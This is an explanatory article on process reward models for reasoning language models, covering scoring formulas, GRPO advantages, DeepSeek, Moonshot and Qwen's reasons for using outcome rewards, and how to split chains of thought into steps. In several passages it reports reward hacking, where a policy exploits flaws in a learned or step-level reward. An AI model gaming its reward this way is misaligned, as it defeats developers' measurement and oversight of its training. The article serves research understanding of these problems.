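# Why reasoning-model developers set process reward models aside: the practical obstacles they reported

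## What is a process reward model, and where does it enter training?

A process reward model (PRM), sometimes called a step verifier, is a machine-learning model that scores each intermediate step of a solution. Researchers built PRMs for language models that write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Step scores can help pick the best of several solutions, steer a solution while the model is writing it, or train the model that writes the solutions. In January 2025 two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, described strong reasoning models trained without a PRM, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists PRMs among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts.

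### One solution, scored four ways

Take the equation 3(x − 2) = x + 8, whose solution is x = 7. Suppose a language model writes:

1. Expand the bracket: 3x − 6 = x + 8.
2. Subtract x from both sides: 2x − 6 = 8.
3. Add 6 to both sides: 2x = 2.
4. Divide both sides by 2: x = 1.

Step 3 is wrong, since 8 + 6 is 14. Step 4 divides correctly but starts from that wrong result. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, which is 1 instead of 7, so the whole solution gets a 0. A PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and might return 0.98, 0.95, 0.04 and 0.10 (numbers invented for illustration). The estimate drops at step 3, where the mistake is.

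Outcome rewards can also give full marks to faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution to a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly found that he uses six a day, but then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and doubled six to get 12. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks because the final answer is right.

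A rule-based reward is an outcome reward that a fixed program computes without a learned model. For mathematics, DeepSeek used a program that compares the answer in a marked box with the known answer. For code, it used a program that runs the submitted code against test cases. An outcome reward model is a learned model that estimates whether a finished solution is correct, so it can be used when no known answer is available. A value model predicts the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct final answer.

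| Scorer | Learned? | What it returns | For the solution above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based reward | No | A program's verdict on the final result | 0 |
| Outcome reward model | Yes | Estimated probability that the finished solution is correct | One low number |
| PRM | Yes | A score for each step | 0.98, 0.95, 0.04, 0.10 |
| Value model | Yes | Estimated chance of ending at a correct answer, from any point | High after step 2, lower after step 3 |

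In practice, the line between a PRM and a value model is blurred, because developers use the name PRM both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that estimate how likely it is to lead to the right answer. These judgments can differ, since a model can write a wrong line, notice it and recover, and a valid step can lead nowhere useful. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts PRMs by whether they learn from correctness labels or from estimates of eventual success.

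### Training a PRM and combining its scores

The training data for a PRM are solutions cut into steps, with a label on each step: 1 for correct, 0 for incorrect. People can supply the labels, or a program can estimate them. The standard training loss is cross-entropy, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes for a solution of K steps as, in slightly simplified notation,

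$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\Big]$$

averaged over the training solutions. Here y_i is the label of step i and r_i is the PRM's estimate that the step is correct. Only one of the two terms is ever active. Step 3 of the algebra solution has the label 0, so a PRM that gives it 0.04 adds about 0.04 to the loss, while a PRM that gives it 0.90 adds about 2.3. Training lowers the total, and confident mistakes cost the most.

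Researchers differ in how they treat the steps after the first error. Uesato and colleagues counted every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used human labels that stopped at the first wrong step, so their PRM learned nothing from later steps.

Comparing whole solutions takes one number for each, so the step scores have to be combined. There are three usual ways:

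- **Product.** Multiply the scores together. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the chance that all of them are. The algebra solution gets about 0.004.
- **Minimum.** Keep the lowest score, here 0.04, on the view that a chain of reasoning is as good as its worst step.
- **Last.** Keep the score of the final step, here 0.10. This suits a PRM whose scores already take account of everything before them.

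Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores and found that using the minimum instead made little difference. The product led to a correct solution on 78.2% of their test problems, and the minimum on 77.6%. They noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with many steps. The bias grows with length, since ten steps at 0.98 each multiply to 0.82 and a hundred such steps to 0.13, though no single step looks doubtful. Liu and colleagues report that the best rule for combining step scores may depend on the PRM.

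### Rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by trial and error. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several complete responses to a question, known as rollouts, and each receives a reward. The training algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts that did better than expected and lowers it for those that did worse. The direction and size of this change depend on the advantage, which is how much better or worse a rollout did than the policy's expected result.

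The algorithm therefore needs an estimate of what to expect. Proximal Policy Optimization, for years the common choice for language models, takes it from a value model trained alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons for dropping that model. It is typically about as large as the policy, which costs memory and computation, and the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. The paper's replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G responses to the same question and uses the group's average reward as the expectation:

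$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, the group had 16 responses. If four are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal.

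Every token in a response shares that response's advantage. If the algebra solution is one of the 12 wrong ones, its two correct opening steps get the same −0.58 as the faulty addition. Deciding how much each part of a response contributed to the reward is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as responses get longer. *DeepSeekMath* capped responses at 1,024 tokens in its main training run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write 32,768 tokens, and later 65,536, with a single reward for the whole response. The errors tend to average out, but only over many samples, because good steps turn up more often in responses that succeed.

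Step rewards were meant to shorten the process. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a PRM scores every step. The algorithm normalises these scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. Suppose the step scores in the group average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The four steps of the algebra solution then have advantages of about −2.1, −2.9, −3.6 and −1.7. Credit now varies by step, and the faulty third step has the largest penalty, but the two correct steps before it are still penalised because their sums include the later errors. In DeepSeek's test on a small, 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version did better on two mathematics benchmarks than the version with one learned score per response.

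### Three uses of a PRM

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N complete solutions, the process reward model scores them all, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Developers can use the same procedure to filter solutions for a later round of training.

A PRM can guide a search by scoring partial solutions, so that the search program extends the promising ones and drops the rest. More frequent scoring does not always help. When Uesato and colleagues picked the best candidate after each step, the final-answer error was one to two percentage points higher than when they ranked complete solutions.

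**Supplying rewards in training.** The PRM's scores enter the advantage and change the policy itself.

Developers object mainly to the third use, reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a PRM is good at reranking responses and can assist a guided search, but that its benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning is limited compared with the extra computation it requires. Liu and colleagues similarly find across the literature that PRMs often beat outcome reward models at selection and search when step labels are reliable, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes do better.

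A PRM has to score many more responses in training than in best-of-N selection. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, so a PRM would have had to score every reasoning step in more than five million responses. Wrong scores also do more harm in training. In best-of-N selection, a wrong score can spoil one answer but doesn't change the model. In training, it makes the model more likely to repeat the same mistake, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to exploit systematic flaws in the PRM. A rule-based reward has no learned judgement to exploit, although its rules can still have gaps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that rule-based checks had stopped models from gaming the reward for answers, and that a PRM lets them game it again at the level of steps.

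### The two early comparisons

The case for PRMs rested largely on two studies. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared process and outcome feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A model that had learned to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, close to the 23.5% for one trained on final answers alone. The gap was larger in the reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's contained a bad step, although disagreement between annotators left wide ranges around both figures. The team also used a PRM in training. It picked the best of 96 candidates for each next step, and the policy then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. The final-answer error was 12.9%, against 12.7% when an outcome reward model chose instead.

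Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset, a stronger model and far more step labels. Their PRM selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from 1,860 samples per problem. It beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote over the answers, and its lead widened as the number of samples grew. These experiments used the PRM only for best-of-N selection from a fixed generator. Lightman and colleagues described reinforcement learning on the generator as a natural next step but deliberately left it out, so their results do not measure how a PRM performs as a training reward.

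## What did DeepSeek, Moonshot, Qwen and others say, and what had they tested?

DeepSeek called its work on PRMs an unsuccessful attempt but gave no results. Moonshot's Kimi Team wrote in *Kimi k1.5* (2025) that its model performed strongly without one. Alibaba's Qwen team released its own PRMs and wrote that the best way to use them in reinforcement learning was still unexplored.

DeepSeek gave its account in the January 2025 preprint and again in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Neither version includes an experiment comparing a model trained with a PRM to one trained with a rule-based reward. In a related comparison that DeepSeek published in 2024, step rewards performed better.

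| Developer | Document | Position on PRMs | Evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | *DeepSeekMath*, February 2024 | Step rewards did better than one learned score per response | Accuracy curves for a small model on two benchmarks |
| DeepSeek | *DeepSeek-R1*, January 2025 | Steps are hard to define and label, policies exploit the PRM, and retraining is costly | None, only a mention of "our experiments" |
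| DeepSeek | Guo and colleagues, September 2025 | The same, now in the supplement | None on PRMs |
| Moonshot | *Kimi k1.5*, January 2025 | Strong performance is possible without one | Benchmark scores of the finished model |
| Qwen | Paper on building PRMs, January 2025 | Best use in reinforcement learning unexplored | Experiments on labelling steps |

### The 2024 comparison

For the test in *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek took a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions, trained it further with several different methods, and plotted the accuracy of each on two benchmarks. Two of the methods were versions of GRPO, one with a single learned score per response (the outcome version) and one with a PRM's score for each step (the process version). The process version computes advantages like this, in slightly simplified notation:

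$$\tilde r_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j}-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}, \qquad \hat A_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\ \operatorname{end}(j)\,\ge\, t} \tilde r_{i,j}$$

Here r_{i,j} is the PRM's score for step j of response i, R is the set of all step scores in the group, and end(j) is the position of the last token in step j. For each token, the second formula adds up the scaled scores of the token's own step and all later steps.

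Because the step scores are added together, the number of steps affects a token's advantage. Suppose every remaining step in a response scores half a standard deviation above the average. The next token then has an advantage of 1.5 with three steps left and 5 with ten, even if seven of the ten only restate earlier steps. Responses in DeepSeek's 2024 training run were short, which limited how large the advantage could get, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses could be at least 32 times as long.

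DeepSeek attributed the process version's better results to its finer signal, which let training strengthen or weaken each step by a different amount. It reported the results only as curves, with no table of final accuracies, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

The comparison also leaves out the design that DeepSeek adopted a year later. Both versions of GRPO in the test used learned rewards, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero combined GRPO with a rule-based reward. The closest method in the 2024 test was online rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model samples solutions, a rule keeps those with the right answer, and the model trains on those. GRPO beat this method too, but GRPO also penalises wrong solutions, whereas rejection sampling only discards them and treats all correct solutions alike. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of a learned score from the benefit of penalties.

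DeepSeek used a rule that checked whether answers were correct to build the training data for its outcome reward model. The model therefore approximated a check that DeepSeek could have run directly on questions with known answers. A PRM that beats the outcome model might still do worse than the check itself.

For the same paper, DeepSeek also trained a larger, 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 responses to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The account of this run describes how the reward model was trained but doesn't specify whether it scored steps or whole responses, so it is unclear whether the run tested process rewards.

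DeepSeek also tried updating the reward model as the policy changed. It trained the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data, and then continued training the policy against the updated reward model. Two rounds of this improved the 7-billion-parameter model, with most of the gain in the first. At that point DeepSeek still named the efficient construction of high-quality PRMs as one of three important directions for reward-model research.

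### What DeepSeek wrote in January 2025

*DeepSeek-R1*, published eleven months later, discusses PRMs in two places. The first, the description of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward, explains why DeepSeek used neither an outcome reward model nor a PRM. DeepSeek had found that a learned reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning, meaning that the policy raises its measured reward without doing the intended task better. Retraining the reward model would also take more computing resources and complicate the training pipeline.

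The second place is the list of unsuccessful attempts, which has an entry on PRMs alone. DeepSeek calls them a reasonable method for guiding a model towards better approaches, and then gives three limitations:

1. It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Automated labelling by models may not give satisfactory results, and manual labelling doesn't scale up well.
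3. A model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it brings the extra cost and complexity already mentioned.

In the list, DeepSeek says a PRM "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, a stronger claim than in the main text, where it says a learned reward model "may" suffer from it. DeepSeek cites a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues for the stronger claim but shows no training run of its own. The objections about hacking and retraining apply to any learned reward model, and only the difficulty of defining and labelling steps is specific to PRMs.

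DeepSeek concluded that, whatever a PRM's merits in reranking and search, its benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was limited relative to the computation it required. The only sign in the entry that DeepSeek tested this is the phrase "our experiments". The entry doesn't give the size of the policy, the source of the step labels, the length of training, the accuracy with and without the PRM, or the amount of added computation. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell whether the PRM was weak, the training was short, or the gain was real but took too much computation.

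The next entry in the same list covers Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a solution piece by piece, exploring several continuations and using a value model to choose among them. DeepSeek prompted its model to tag each reasoning step, searched for answers using a pre-trained value model, and then trained both the policy and the value model on the results. DeepSeek reported two problems. Text has vastly more possible continuations than chess, and when DeepSeek capped the number explored at each point, the search could get stuck on a mediocre solution. It was also hard to train a value model precise enough to guide every step. A PRM used to guide a search would do much the same job as that value model, so this is some of the more useful evidence in the list, though it concerns search and not step rewards.

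DeepSeek places these failures in the early stages of developing DeepSeek-R1. A later version of the paper adds that DeepSeek's first reinforcement learning experiments used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, a demanding American high-school mathematics competition, and both tended to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. Clear gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters and more. DeepSeek doesn't say which model it used to test its PRM, but if it was one of the smaller ones, outcome rewards were failing on that model too.

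DeepSeek introduced its list of failures by saying that they do not imply that "these approaches are incapable of developing effective reasoning models". Citing the paper as proof that PRMs don't work therefore goes further than DeepSeek did.

### What changed in the *Nature* version

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* moves the entry on PRMs from the main text to the supplement. The wording is the same apart from small changes to the citations, and the caveat at the head of the list is still there.

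Peer review did lead to changes in other parts of the paper. DeepSeek toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data it had used, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The only appendix in the January preprint listed contributors, whereas the *Nature* supplement has 16 figures and 29 tables. None of their titles refers to a PRM, but the supplement does include a figure on reward hacking and an experiment on the value model, a close relative of the PRM.

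In that experiment, DeepSeek compared GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which relies on a value model. It used a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token, and tested on MATH problems. PPO's λ setting controls how much the advantage relies on the value model's predictions partway through a response. At 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At 1.0, where the advantage is calculated from the final reward and the value model's prediction serves only as a baseline, PPO came close to GRPO.

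DeepSeek argues that value models struggle particularly with long chains of thought, because a model that reflects on its work may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, making a partial response a poor guide to the final reward. A PRM that estimates the chance of eventual success would have the same problem. It would matter less for a PRM that judges only whether a given line is correct, because a later correction does not change whether that line was right.

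In the main text, Guo and colleagues give a more positive reason for leaving the reasoning alone. They based the reward on the final answer and did not constrain how the model reached it. They also skipped the usual first stage, in which a model imitates example solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. They don't apply this argument to PRMs, but it would extend naturally to a PRM trained on human step labels.

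DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The January preprint had given the final figure as 71.0%. This rise is DeepSeek's best evidence on the subject. It shows that a large model can learn to reason well from outcome rewards, but there is no second run with step rewards for comparison.

### Moonshot and Qwen

Moonshot made a weaker claim than DeepSeek. *Kimi k1.5* reports that Moonshot's simpler method performed strongly without "more complex techniques" such as Monte Carlo tree search, value functions and PRMs. It doesn't say that the team had tried PRMs and abandoned them.

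The Kimi Team's explanation concerns the length of the chain of thought. A conventional search program keeps a tree of partial solutions. A separate model, called a critic, evaluates each branch, and the program extends the most promising one. The Kimi Team observed that the thoughts and the critic's feedback can both be written as text. A single model could therefore write an idea, assess it, drop it and try another within one long response. The length of the response then serves the same role as the computing budget in a tree search.

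To make room for this, the team trained with a context window of 128,000 tokens and found that performance kept improving as the window grew. On this view, a good reasoning model does much of the work an external step scorer would do during a search, which is a reason to expect less from a PRM as a search guide. It has less bearing on whether a PRM could supply useful rewards while the model is still learning to assess its own steps.

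The team said it dropped the value model because training was more efficient without one, and because it suspected that penalising wrong turns would discourage a policy from learning to recover from them. It applied this hypothesis to value functions and did not extend it to PRMs.

Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5 on AIME 2024 and 96.2 on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. Moonshot described this as matching OpenAI's o1, the first of the well-known reasoning models. The two models come from different companies and differ in base model and training data, so comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of any single factor. The scores do show that a PRM wasn't needed to reach that level.

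Qwen's position was different because it had working PRMs. Its January 2025 paper dealt mainly with the difficulty of labelling steps and treated the use of PRMs in reinforcement learning as an open question. When the team later trained its reasoning model QwQ-32B, it based rewards on an answer verifier for mathematics and on running the code for coding tasks. That choice is consistent with doubts about PRMs as training rewards, but Qwen didn't report that PRMs had failed in that role.

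### The rewards they used instead

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward combined a rule-based check of the final answer with a format reward, which checked that the model had put its reasoning between a pair of markers, separate from the answer. Neither part assessed the content of the reasoning.

A reward this simple needs questions with checkable answers, and DeepSeek's later documentation lists the ones it gathered for reinforcement learning:

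- **Mathematics:** 26,000 problems, including exam questions and competition problems.
- **Code:** 17,000 competition problems and 8,000 bug-fixing problems.
- **Science:** 22,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly in chemistry and biology.
- **Logic:** 15,000 puzzles and other problems that a program can check.

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. This choice, made before training began, removed much of the difficulty of judging reasoning.

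The Kimi Team used a 0-or-1 reward as well. For code, the reward depended on whether the program passed its tests. Many problems from the web came without tests, so the team devised a way to generate them automatically. For other questions with free-form answers, a simple rule may fail to match equivalent expressions that are written differently, so the team trained a reward model to predict whether the response's answer agreed with the reference answer.

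This answer-checker is a learned model, so Moonshot did not avoid learned rewards altogether. But its task is much narrower than a PRM's, because it only checks whether an answer matches a known correct one, while a PRM usually has to judge whether a step is sound without a reference. DeepSeek came to a similar view. The *Nature* supplement names two reward methods that had held up well against reward hacking, a fixed rule and a language model that compares an answer with a known correct one. DeepSeek found the language model especially effective for answers of a phrase or a sentence, and less suitable for long or open-ended writing.

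The Kimi Team computed training updates by subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward, as GRPO does, but left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If four of 16 responses are right, each right one gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. A further term then adjusts these values to discourage large changes to the policy.

The team also added a reward for brevity, because responses grew much longer as training went on. For response i in a group, it first computed

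$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\operatorname{len}(i) - \operatorname{min\_len}}{\operatorname{max\_len} - \operatorname{min\_len}}$$

where min_len and max_len are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses in the group. A correct response receives λ_i, and a wrong one receives λ_i only when it is negative. Take a group whose responses run from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. A correct response of 2,000 tokens gets a bonus of 0.5, one of 6,000 gets nothing, and one of 10,000 loses 0.5. A wrong response of 2,000 tokens gets no bonus. The team multiplied this by a weight and added it to the main reward. Because the penalty could slow learning early on, it trained without it at first.

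Outcome rewards can still reward right answers reached by wrong reasoning, as in the face-mask example. *Kimi k1.5* deals with this by removing questions where it is likely to happen. The team excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions. For general question answering, it also asked a model to guess each answer without writing out any reasoning, and discarded the question if any of eight guesses was right. Multiple-choice questions would rarely survive that test, because random guessing among four options succeeds at least once in eight tries about 90% of the time.

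DeepSeek, by contrast, kept its 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, which have four to eight options each. A random guess on these earns full marks 12.5% to 25% of the time, regardless of the reasoning. The two companies therefore accepted different amounts of reward for lucky guesses, and neither used step scores to reduce it.

DeepSeek did check some of the model's reasoning, though not as part of the reward. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, it sampled solutions from the model and kept about 600,000 as examples for further training. To judge some of the sampled solutions, it gave each one to another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, along with the reference answer. *DeepSeek-R1* includes an example prompt that instructs the judge to accept a solution only if both its reasoning and its conclusion agree with the reference. The judge returns one verdict for the whole solution,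 so it isn't a PRM, but it can reject a solution for bad reasoning even when the final answer is right.

DeepSeek also used learned reward models for requests with no single correct answer, such as creative writing. It trained one for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, both on ranked responses. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, it relied on human annotation to create training examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps, far fewer than for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek explained that a policy becomes more likely to exploit a learned reward as training continues.

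## What counts as a step in a long chain of thought?

DeepSeek's first objection to PRMs in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* is that a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning. The paper makes this point in one sentence and gives no example. The definition matters because developers have to divide solutions into steps both to label the training data and to score each new solution with the PRM. In school algebra, each line usually contains one step, so the divisions seem obvious, but a reasoning model's chain of thought can run for thousands of tokens without any such layout.

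A long chain of thought is easy to split into steps, but it is harder to make each step small enough to show where an error lies and complete enough for anyone to judge.

### Ways to cut a solution

Most developers use layout to divide a chain of thought into steps. The simplest rule starts a new step at every line break. Qwen's team split the text at blank lines, so each paragraph is a step (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*). *PACR* (2025), a method that rewards a model as its confidence in the known answer rises, starts a new step at a line break or at a full stop followed by a space, so its steps are close to sentences. Requiring the space avoids splitting decimals such as 3.5, but the rule still splits text such as "approx. 14" after the abbreviation.

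Rules that split a chain of thought by its formatting take almost no effort to apply, but the number of steps then depends on how the model formats its writing. The same derivation might get one score if it is written as a single paragraph and twenty if each equation has its own paragraph. A policy can also change its number of steps during training by changing its formatting.

The model can instead mark its own steps, so that the divisions follow meaning. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, told models to put each step between a pair of tags and, for one type of problem, to work out exactly one unknown per step. This works when the problem has a known structure and the model follows the instruction.

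Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, ended a step wherever the model's confidence in its next token fell below a threshold. They set the threshold to select about 2% of tokens, a figure they took from a claim about how much of human thinking is deliberate. In mathematical solutions from a small Mistral model, only 2.7% of these low-confidence tokens were line breaks, while about 21% were inside mathematical expressions. In code, 80% were in comments, mostly comments planning the lines to come. Splitting at line breaks therefore misses most of the points where the model's confidence was low.

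The same team also tested how much it matters where in a solution a PRM assigns its scores. Several PRMs picked the best of 64 solutions, scoring them first at the usual positions and then at five random ones. Accuracy changed by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and one of the team's own PRMs did better with the random positions. Where the solutions were divided into steps hardly mattered here, but they came from a model that doesn't write long chains of thought.

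### One passage under two rules

Suppose a reasoning model solves the earlier equation, 3(x − 2) = x + 8, like this:

> Expand the bracket. That gives 3x − 2 = x + 8. Wait, the 3 multiplies the 2 as well. So it is 3x − 6 = x + 8.
>
> Then 2x = 14. So x = 7.

Splitting the text by sentence gives six steps, and splitting it at blank lines gives two. The table shows made-up PRM scores for both splits and the advantages that the process version of GRPO would compute from them. As before, the group's step scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.35.

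| Text | Score, by sentence | Advantage | Score, by paragraph | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the bracket. | 0.97 | +1.9 | 0.90 | +1.3 |
| That gives 3x − 2 = x + 8. | 0.05 | +1.1 | 0.90 | +1.3 |
| Wait, the 3 multiplies the 2 as well. | 0.95 | +3.0 | 0.90 | +1.3 |
| So it is 3x − 6 = x + 8. | 0.96 | +2.3 | 0.90 | +1.3 |
| Then 2x = 14. | 0.97 | +1.5 | 0.97 | +0.8 |
| So x = 7. | 0.97 | +0.8 | 0.97 | +0.8 |

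In best-of-N selection, a developer who rates each solution by its lowest step score would give this one 0.05 under the sentence rule and 0.90 under the paragraph rule. Using the last step's score instead gives 0.97 under both rules. In training, the sentence that catches the mistake has an advantage of +3.0 under one rule and +1.3 under the other. The mistake has a positive advantage under both because good steps follow it.

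A strict judge could also reasonably give the first paragraph 0.10 instead of 0.90, because it contains an error as well as the correction. A confidence rule might end a step just after the "2" in "3x − 2", which would locate the error precisely but split the equation.

### Mistakes that the model later repairs

Before reasoning models, developers could assume that a solution rarely recovered from a mistake. So the two early studies either marked every step after the first error as wrong or left those steps unlabelled. Zhang and colleagues removed such steps from Qwen's training data, arguing that their validity no longer mattered.

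None of these choices suits the bracket passage. Marking the later steps as wrong would mislabel the correction and the right answer. Leaving them out would give a PRM no examples of recovery to learn from.

A chain can also go from wrong to right and back to wrong, which a label that marks only the first error can't record. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a model's attempt at a geometry problem in which a chord AB cuts off an arc of 120 degrees and a point C lies on that arc. The model writes that angle ACB is 60 degrees, then writes that this may be wrong, then returns to 60. The angle is actually 120 degrees, half of the 240-degree arc on the other side of the chord, so the doubt was right and the statements before and after it were wrong.

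Yang and colleagues replaced the first-error convention with two rules. They label a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake without fixing it (error propagation), and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach free of errors (error cessation). Under these rules, the three geometry statements would be labeled incorrect, correct and incorrect, in that order.

Successful repairs are less common than the amount of rechecking in these texts might suggest. He, Li and colleagues (2025) had people annotate long chains of thought for *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* and found that about 68% of the reflections did not help to reach a right answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that, for eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, the text after the first candidate answer mostly confirmed that answer. The study counts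 only this later text as reflection, so it would not include a repair made before any candidate answer, like the one in the bracket passage. Frequent confirmation also creates a labelling problem, since a third check of a correct result is correct but adds nothing.

### What "correct" means for a question, a plan or an abandoned attempt

The question "Could I use the law of cosines here?" makes no claim, so it is neither true nor false. An annotator who can only label steps correct or incorrect will probably mark it correct, and the PRM will learn to reward such questions.

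Developers tend to judge a plan by whether it is useful rather than whether it is true. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) describes a method that splits each step into a plan and its execution and scores them separately. A program labels each one by having the model that wrote it generate five continuations from that point. For a plan, this tests whether that particular model can finish from it. A stronger model might succeed with a plan that a weaker one can't complete, so the same plan could get different labels.

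An abandoned attempt is the hardest of the three. Suppose a model tries substitution, does ten lines of correct algebra, gets nowhere and switches method. Every line is valid, and under error cessation the new approach is fine too. But *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a labelling prompt in which the judge sees the rest of the solution and must mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to correct a flaw in it, including a misleading direction. The judge could therefore reject the same ten lines. It would be using hindsight, whereas a PRM normally scores a step before the rest of the solution exists.

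He and colleagues had annotators record separately whether each part of a solution changed strategy, was useful, contained an error, or included a reflection that worked. Under this scheme, the abandoned substitution would count as error-free but not useful. A training algorithm still needs a single number, so someone has to decide how much to reward a valid step that leads nowhere.

### Tests on long chains of thought

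Yang and colleagues tested three public PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was right, while in the other the model had made a mistake and corrected it. The PRMs classified each solution as correct or incorrect. On the self-correcting set, accuracy fell from 98% to 88% for Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, from 93% to 59% for Skywork's PRM, and from 79% to 27% for Math-Shepherd, an earlier PRM. These drops may overstate the failure, because a PRM should give the mistaken step a low score, even if that score then causes the whole solution to be classified as incorrect.

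He and colleagues built a larger test, DeltaBench, from 1,236 long chains of thought in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The chains came from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. A chain often had too many steps for people to label, and many steps were too small to mean much. The team therefore split each chain at blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then labelled every section. The average chain had 16 sections and about 4,400 tokens, or roughly 275 tokens per section.

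The models had to find every section that contained errors. They were scored on F1, which combines the share of erroneous sections found with the share of flagged sections that contained errors. The best PRM, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, scored 29.2 out of 100. A version ten times the size scored 26.4, and Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 2.2. GPT-4-turbo, prompted to look for errors, scored highest, at 40.8, but DeepSeek-R1 scored only 28.4 when prompted to do the same.

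Qwen's smaller PRM had scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. ProcessBench uses shorter solutions, requires finding only the first wrong step, and is scored differently. DeltaBench also put the PRMs at some disadvantage because it scored them on sections larger than the steps they were trained on, and flagged any section that scored more than one standard deviation below the average. Unfamiliar subjects don't explain the result, since Qwen's smaller PRM did just as badly on DeltaBench's mathematics problems alone, with 29.6. All the PRMs and prompted models date from early 2025 or before.

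Reasoning models write a rambling chain of thought and then a tidy final response. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM to score both texts for 1,000 problems solved by DeepSeek-R1 and by a Gemini model. The scores separated the two models fairly well on the final responses but overlapped heavily on the chains of thought. This is only indirect evidence, because nobody had established that one model's reasoning was better.

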